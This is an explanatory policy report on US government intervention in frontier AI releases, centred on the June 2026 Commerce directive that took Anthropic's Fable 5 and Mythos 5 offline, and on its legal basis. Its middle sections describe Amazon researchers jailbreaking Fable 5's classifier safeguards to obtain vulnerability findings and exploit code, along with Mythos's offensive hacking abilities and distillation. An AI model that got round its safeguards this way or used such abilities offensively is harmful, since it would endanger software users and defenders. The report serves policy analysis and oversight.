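# Government power over the release of frontier AI models, and the case for a transparent framework

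## How governments can intervene in the release of an AI model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. Few companies can build one. The best known are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google. Until 2026, American developers largely decided when to release a model and who could use it. In June of that year, the United States government began to take part in those decisions. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary government reviews before release. Ten days later, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to take two models offline. The dispute that followed is about how far this power should reach and whether the government should publish the rules for using it.

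### How a model reaches its users

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted. With hosted access, a developer keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's and lets customers send requests over the internet. Because every request passes through those servers, the developer can cut off one customer, one country or everybody within hours. In June 2026 officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its two models down, according to people who spoke to Axios for *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*.

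Hosted access also lets a developer choose which customers to admit. A trusted partner is an organisation that may use a model before the public can. Releasing models in steps goes back at least to 2019, when OpenAI published GPT-2 in stages to give people time to study it, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI.

The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights and run them on their own machines, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. The Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model this way on 16 June 2026, four days after the Commerce directive. American officials assessed GLM-5.2 but could not shut off access to it.

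Analysts disagree about how much open-weight models weaken control over hosted ones. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as a sign that they no longer think anyone can confine AI hacking skills to well-meaning users. RUSI agrees that open models have come close to closed ones on cyber benchmarks, but finds that closed models are still better at the deepest reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. If RUSI is right, restricting a hosted model delays the spread of these skills, but the delay gets shorter as open models improve.

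### Five forms of intervention

Governments have several ways to affect a release. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Form | What the government does | What it needs in law |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by agreement | Examines a model before or after release | The developer's consent |
| Informal request | Asks a developer to delay or narrow a release | Nothing, since the developer may refuse |
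| Exclusion from purchasing | Bars agencies, and sometimes their contractors, from using a developer's products | Authority under procurement law |
| Licence requirement | Forbids a release or an export until an agency approves it | A statute that gives an agency licensing power over the activity |
| Order to withdraw | Makes a developer end access to a model already in use | A statute that lets an agency or a court halt the activity |

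These interventions are harder to rank in practice than in law. A government needs no legal authority to make a request, but the company that receives it may also sell to the government, or fear what the government could do next. For example, after Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, the government designated it a "supply chain risk", a label that effectively excludes it from government purchasing. Anthropic sued. RUSI argues that a company in that position has little leverage to turn down a "voluntary" arrangement. Companies may also have a reason to agree, because early status as a government partner can help them win contracts. If developers come to wait for approval that the law doesn't require, the result is de facto licensing.

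When the government excludes a developer, it also loses access to the developer's product. By May 2026 other agencies were looking for exceptions to the Pentagon's decision, and a person quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) said the agencies did not want to be bound by "a failed negotiation by the Pentagon".

The two strongest forms, a licence requirement and an order to withdraw, can overlap. The Commerce directive formally required a licence for use by foreign nationals, but it had the effect of an order to withdraw because Anthropic cut off all its customers to comply.

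Most of these tools apply when a model is released, which Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, thinks is a mistake. She told Axios that companies have such strong reasons to launch quickly that any check before release is likely to be rushed. An unreleased model may still leak, or staff may misuse it. She would have assessors examine the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, such as every quarter.

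### United States policy before June 2026

Federal policy began with voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which the Biden administration announced on 21 July 2023. The companies agreed to have people inside and outside the firm test their models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), with cybersecurity and biosecurity as priorities, and to protect their model weights from theft. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out that the commitments did not explain how a bad test result should affect the decision to release a model. On open weights, the paper adds, the companies promised only to release them "only when intended", with no guidance on how to make that decision.

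Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, added a legal duty to report. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) invoked the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply for national defence. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, their protection of the weights and their red-team results, including tests of whether a model could find software vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. Until the Secretary set other conditions, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequences, so developers could tell from their own records whether they had to report. The section gave no official the power to delay or block a model's release.

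Testing by agreement came next. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

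President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the testing office but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI's job was still to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In December 2025 another White House order told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The administration was therefore open to some federal rules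 on disclosure, but companies still decided whether to release their models.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could see capabilities that the safeguards might otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies could take part, and the agreements allowed testing in classified settings.

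CAISI had little legal backing. FedScoop noted that Congress has never formally authorised it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described a bill that would raise its funding, but only to a $20 million ceiling set by a House committee, and doubted that money alone would give it the authority its tasks require. The public also saw little of its work. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observed that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing and did not cover every frontier developer.

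The office has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), as NIST's page on the center shows. Most documents of the dispute use the older name.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's decision to hold back its own model changed the administration's course. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic gave access to 11 launch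 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in its model looking formidable, so outside tests matter. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. It was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and averaged 22 steps against 16 for the next best model. The institute found that a later version finished in 6 of 10. The simulated networks had no active defenders,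 and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The results are therefore evidence that the model can attack small, poorly defended systems, but they don't show how it would fare against well-defended ones.

Others thought the alarm was excessive. A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security professionals had reacted much more calmly than governments. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and relayed sceptics' fair point about consistency, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This suggests that other developers had similar models or soon would, and that a policy made for Anthropic alone would not last.

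In late April, before that evidence was available, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* attributed the objection to security concerns and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic told Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" and that it was talking to the government about additional parties. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said this followed weeks of close collaboration with its partners, the security industry and the US government, among others. It is hard to tell from outside whether the objection delayed the expansion or only shaped it. President Trump signed the executive order also on 2 June, and NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety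 order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) attributed that policy reversal in particular to alarm over Mythos Preview.

### Five tests of transparency

A government can be open about one part of a decision and closed about another, so it helps to consider each part separately. A process for restricting models is transparent to the extent that an outsider can answer five questions about it.

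1. Who decides? Some identifiable office should hold the power and answer for its use.
2. On what published criteria? Developers should be able to read in advance which models the rules cover and what finding leads to a restriction.
3. With what notice and reasons to the developer? The company needs to know the grounds well enough to correct a mistake, and to know them before the decision takes effect unless the danger is immediate.
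4. Subject to what independent review? A court or another body outside the deciding office should be able to examine the decision and overturn it.
5. With what report to the public? Afterwards the government should disclose what it did and why, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

Commentators on the 2026 cases have raised similar questions. RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what recourse those left out will have. Axios asks how the public will know that a decision was justified.

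The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 does well on the first two tests, because the order named the Secretary of Commerce and stated the reporting threshold. It does poorly on the fifth, because section 4.2 required reports to the government but did not require anyone to publish them. The White House's objection to wider Mythos access does badly on almost all the tests. The public learned of it from press reports and an anonymous official, and there was no published criterion for accepting 50 organisations but not 120.

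Technical competence is not enough to meet the fourth test. CAISI can measure a model well and still have no say over what officials do with the results, and its independence from those officials is in doubt. According to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story that PBS News published in November 2026, the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

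### Secret questions and secret rules

Much of the argument over the government's reviews of AI models depends on the distinction between keeping the tests secret and keeping the rules secret. Schools make the same distinction when they keep exam questions secret until the day of the exam but publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the way to appeal.

Agencies have good reasons to hide test questions. A developer that has the questions can train its model on the answers, deliberately or by accident, and the score then measures memory. In cybersecurity, the questions may also describe working attacks. An agency can protect questions inside a public programme. In July 2026, for example, NIST announced a platform that grades models on data it does not share (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The methods can also be public. NIST has asked for comments by 22 February 2027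 on draft practices for measuring how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

When the rules of a review are secret, a developer cannot plan a release or show that officials have departed from their own procedure, because it does not know which models the review covers, how long it may last or what follows from a bad result. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House withheld both the framework document and the testing metrics when it said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the review framework under the executive order. Withholding the document keeps the rules secret, though the metrics may contain only test questions.

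Whether a threshold can safely be published depends on what it measures. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold as a quantity of computation, and publishing that number revealed nothing sensitive. The current executive order bases its threshold on hacking ability and classifies it. To state such a threshold exactly, officials might have to describe the tasks a model must complete to cross it, and a developer that knew those tasks could train a model to fall just short. That is a reason to withhold the exact score, but not the name of the office that sets the threshold, the length of a review or the route for an objection, none of which would help an attacker.

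## The order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed the executive order. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to cyber defenders in Project Glasswing. Both were offline worldwide three days after their release.

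### A report from Amazon

Fable 5's main protection was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and stop the model from answering requests that look like hacking. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic set them to block many probably harmless requests too. Anthropic reasoned that a user who got past the classifiers would usually get help only with these lower-risk requests, not access to the model's dangerous skills. It had warned at launch that no developer could rule out jailbreaking, the term for getting past a model's safeguards.

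The government knew the launch was coming. American officials, Britain's AI Security Institute and private firms had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards beforehand, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It is less clear how far officials consented to the release. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic maintains that it had explicit approval to deploy Fable 5. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company made the weaker claim that officials had heard about the release several times and had not objected. No law required approval, so it is hard to know what form approval would have taken or which office could have given it.

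Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China, and Anthropic cut off its access. The White House told Axios that it had first threatened export controls, but a source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had acted without such a threat.

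Then Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Its researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. They told Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources say the subject came up by chance on a call about something else, and that Jassy stressed he was worried about every developer's frontier models. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

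### Friday 12 June

Senior officials, including Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, met on Friday morning. That afternoon, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with about half a dozen officials, who at various points included Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler. Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

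The two sides give incompatible accounts of those hours. Officials told Politico that they urged Anthropic to withdraw the model and work with them on a repair, and that Amodei asked for more time and information but promised nothing. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A person close to Anthropic replied that officials did not beg or ask, but gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. An Anthropic source told Axios that this demand came at 1 p.m. In both accounts, officials demanded a complete withdrawal before any legal order existed. The accounts differ on whether officials offered Anthropic a way to keep working with them and gave it enough information to fix the problem.

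The Commerce directive, a letter from Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The public knows its wording because reporters obtained copies. Lutnick required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to passages quoted by Bloomberg and reprinted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for non-compliance. President Trump had personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026). By about 10 p.m. nobody outside Anthropic could use either model.

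### Why an order about foreigners also stopped Americans

Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. The directive covered deemed exports, so a Canadian engineer in Seattle counted as a foreign recipient, and so did Anthropic's own foreign staff. To keep the models online, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every person sending a request. It had no reliable way to check this in real time, and the order took effect immediately, so the only way it saw to comply was to turn the models off for everyone.

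Officials may have intended that result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for Americans as well and chose export controls knowing what compliance would involve. The sequence of events supports this reading, since officials had asked for a complete takedown that afternoon and turned to a restriction based on nationality only when they didn't get one. An official also told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration so that the government could strengthen its own defences, which is a reason to delay a model for all users.

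One reported motive does concern foreigners. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access in conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls. If that is right, Anthropic had no chance to answer one of the reasons for the order.

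### The dispute over the evidence

The government has published very little of its case. According to a Reuters story, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. He gave no facts to support this. Anonymous officials said they had checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote on X that he did not believe the jailbreak was simple or unserious.

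On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Its 30 June account added that Fable 5 had also produced the exploit code. Anthropic tested other models on the same material, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

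Anthropic has a stake in the results of these tests and did not publish enough detail for others to repeat them. It did show Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. She told Axios that officials' reaction seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents and that defenders need AI models to do this kind of work. Anthropic chose her, but she publicly assessed the report itself under her own name, which no government official has done in comparable detail.

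Officials may have had reason to worry even if Anthropic is right about the flaw. Anthropic compared what the bypass released with what other models already provide, while officials seem to have compared the models themselves. One told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. On that view, GPT-5.5 giving the same answer is little reassurance, because its safeguards have less to hold back. The risk then depends on how likely a narrow bypass is to lead someone to a broad one.

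Anthropic's partial answer was that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking skills, and that it had other defences, such as monitoring, to catch people who tried. But it also wrote that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The available evidence supports Anthropic's description of the flaw as minor, but doesn't settle how much risk remained in the model, and the two sides had no agreed scale for judging it. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it.

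### Customers and allies

The shutdown hit security teams hardest. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Glasswing in early June. Many were still using it to look for flaws in their own systems. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that the order shortened the time defenders have before attackers put frontier AI to full use. On 14 June more than a hundred cyber and technology executives, including some from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban, writing that it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage for ordinary customers.

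The order may also discourage voluntary testing. Anthropic had let the government examine Fable 5 before release, and the government still issued the order. An unnamed legal expert asked Bloomberg Government why another developer would cooperate after seeing that. Developers may instead cooperate more closely to avoid the same treatment. Anthropic itself began cooperating more closely within three weeks.

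Allied governments lost access with everyone else. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. The order also conflicted with the administration's own trade policy. President Trump had created a programme in July 2025 to sell American AI to allies as ready-made packages of infrastructure, tools and models (Axios, *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026), but buyers now had to consider that Washington could withdraw the model overnight.

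### The two lifting letters

Talks began the next day. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown led the company's side with its policy chief, Sarah Heck. Senior security researchers flew to Washington to go through the technical findings. The talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday 16 June, according to Herrera and Nolan, but the two sides stayed in contact. Amodei mostly stayed out of the later talks with Commerce, and people familiar with them told Wingrove and Metz that this reduced the friction.

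On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Annex A of the letter listed these partners, and Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to them, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of partners at more than 100 American companies and agencies. Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait for access.

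Lutnick's stated reasons were "significant progress" in addressing the risks, a departmental evaluation of "diversion risks" and Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* notes that he didn't elaborate on that commitment. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The published extracts contain no criterion for getting onto it.

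Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had more safeguards than Mythos 5. Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. The most likely explanation is that officials could name and vet every user of Mythos 5, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

The second letter, on 30 June, lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks proactively, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. According to Sobhan, he added that the department could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He also wrote on X that his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the launch had needed nobody's permission before the directive.

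Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the department. Anthropic said it had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. It also reported that researchers at CAISI, the government's testing office, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

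The company's promises went well beyond repairing one flaw. Anthropic committed itself to:

- give designated officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them before broad release;
- notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them;
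- set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing;
- work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Anthropic was already doing some of this. But Lutnick could use his right to restore the controls to enforce the commitments named in his letter, including cooperation on models that did not yet exist. In the same post, Anthropic asked for rules to be set in "strong regulation" and applied equally to all frontier developers.

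### Twelve questions from Congress

On 18 June, while the models were still offline, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu asked for a response by 26 June and offered to hear sensitive parts in a classified session. The table groups their twelve questions and shows what has since become public.

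| Subject | What the members asked | Public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 1. Which laws does the department rely on? | Yes, from copies of the directive |
| | 2. Did it follow the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies? If not, why not? | In part, from Kessler |
| Evidence | 3. What facts show a risk of military-intelligence use? | No |
| | 4. Which technical evaluations support the finding, and who prepared them? | In part, from Kessler |
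| Equal treatment | 5. Do other models have the same capability, and did the department judge them all by one standard? | Only from Anthropic and an unnamed official |
| | 12. Will other developers get such letters, and will any general control go through public rulemaking? | In part, from Kessler |
| Prior notice | 6. When and how did officials first raise their concern? | Only in press accounts |
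| | 7. Did they first ask for a voluntary pause or repair, and share their facts? | Only in conflicting accounts |
| Conditions for lifting | 8. What criteria would lead the department to rescind the requirement? | Reasons afterwards, but no criteria |
| | 9. What are the criteria and timeline for restoring public access? | Reasons afterwards, but no criteria |
| | 10. What are the criteria and timeline for granting a licence? | An application procedure, but no criteria |
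| | 11. Who decides whether access can return? | Lutnick, who signed both lifting letters |

Most of the official answers come from a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July. Kessler's prepared statement for the hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), requests an increase in enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million and does not mention Anthropic. He discussed the directive because members asked about it.

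Law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two sources of legal authority in the directive: a power over emerging technologies in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a regulation on military-intelligence users. Lawyers dispute whether either applies to a model that customers use over the internet, and one customer with employees in Canada has sued. Kessler testified that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. According to S&P Global (2026), he reasoned that "is informed" letters do not need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications do. That explains why the department skipped the licensing process, but the members had asked about the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act for identifying an emerging technology. The reported testimony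 does not settle that question.

Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. He said the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. CAISI reportedly praised both sets of safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account, but not impossible, because a very capable model can remain risky even with strong safeguards. Without CAISI's evaluation, outsiders can't tell what it had found by 12 June, or whether it had examined Amazon's technique in the day or so between Jassy's call and the directive.

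Kessler gave mixed answers on equal treatment. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that he called the restrictions a step towards objective, government-wide standards and expected more rules on frontier releases. Yet when Keith Self, a Republican member, asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement, Kessler replied that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". Ami Bera, a Democrat, asked what would make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. By then OpenAI had limited a launch at the government's request, without receiving a letter of this kind.

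The questions about prior notice depend on the disputed calls of 12 June. Kessler took part in some of them and could have answered from memory, but the reported exchanges do not cover the point. The two letters show, after the fact, what Lutnick accepted as conditions for lifting the order. Another developer in Anthropic's position could learn from them what Anthropic offered, but not whether the repair alone would have been enough.

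## Whether existing law lets the US government restrict a model

Lutnick withdrew the Commerce directive before any court ruled on it, so the legal question it raised is still open. Congress has passed no law that expressly lets an official approve or halt the release of an AI model. The administration has instead relied on laws written for other purposes, mainly export control and military purchasing.

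### The powers Lutnick cited

The Commerce Department controls exports through the Export Administration Regulations, which rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Normally it publishes a rule that describes an item, assigns it a classification number and lists the destinations for which every exporter needs a licence. It can instead send an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without the public notice and comment that usually precede a new rule, as Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

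The department has sent such letters for years. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used them fairly regularly for semiconductors and chipmaking equipment bound for particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions. The Commerce directive used the same tool but named no customer and applied worldwide.

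One of the two powers Lutnick cited, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for concern about that risk. But the directive applied to every foreign person. Even Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was evaluating, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on military-intelligence grounds unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

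The department could defend the breadth as a precaution, because an intelligence officer can sign up through a front company in a friendly country. That is a good argument for checking customers' identities but a weaker one for restricting Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the company already knows.

The other power, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It suits a new AI model better because it is not tied to military-intelligence users. But it covers technologies that officials have identified through an interagency process set out in the same section. According to Kessler, no interagency review took place. If that identification has to come first, the department did not meet a condition for using this power.

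It is also unclear what item the department was controlling. In January 2025 the Biden administration put some model weights on the control list through the AI Diffusion Rule, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. According to Mayer Brown, the directive was the first time the department had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item. Lutnick did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary.

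### Whether answering a prompt exports anything

When a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, the model returns text, but its weights stay on the server. To require a licence for this, the department has to show that answering the prompt exports the model. The regulations cover technology that a company sends abroad and the deemed exports that made the directive so disruptive.

A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because potential access does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its answer as a release of the model.

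BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. BIS can change its interpretation, but a company that has followed published guidance for years would expect notice of the change before facing criminal penalties.

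In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The bill had not become law when Lutnick sent his letter. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access. It is at most weak evidence of that, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that an agency may already have.

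The regulations also exempt software that its maker has published. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic, since Fable 5 was widely available. But Anthropic had given the public access to the model's answers without ever publishing the model itself. Mythos 5 fits the exemption even less well, because only vetted organisations could use it. A developer that had already put its weights online for anyone to download would have a much stronger claim.

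The government's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model without seeing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models this way. If enough answers can reproduce the technology, the government can argue that giving access to the model amounts to releasing the technology.

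Harvard Law Review argues that a model's answer should not count as a release merely because distillation is possible. It compares the answer to object code, the nearly unreadable form of software that computers run. An expert can work backwards from object code, slowly and imperfectly, to the readable source code that programmers write, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.

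The comparison with object code is persuasive for a foreign national in Seattle, but less complete for a customer abroad, because the exclusion concerns releases inside the United States. It also depends on how well distillation works. Copying a model from its answers may prove much easier than reconstructing a program from object code, which would give the department a better reason to treat the two differently. But distillation requires many questions, and a developer can look for that pattern and block the accounts responsible, so the risk is more a reason to control bulk access than to stop a Canadian programmer from asking one question.

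Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a theory that avoids the problem of release. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Mythos 5 writes working attack instructions for a foreign user, those instructions may be controlled technology, and Anthropic has plainly released them to the user.

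This theory would justify controlling dangerous answers, but the directive covered all answers, including help with a tax return. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter targeted the models and named no controlled items that their outputs would help anyone build. There is also no output to control until a user sends a prompt. Rozenshtein himself thinks a complete ban would need a further justification: that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the filters were that weak.

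He nevertheless called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Harvard Law Review, which had seen the letter, called its legal backing "novel and uncertain". Both think the department's legal case is strongest for the weights, so they disagree less than those phrases suggest. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives a release of technology. The legal case is weakest for customers, who were almost everyone the directive affected.

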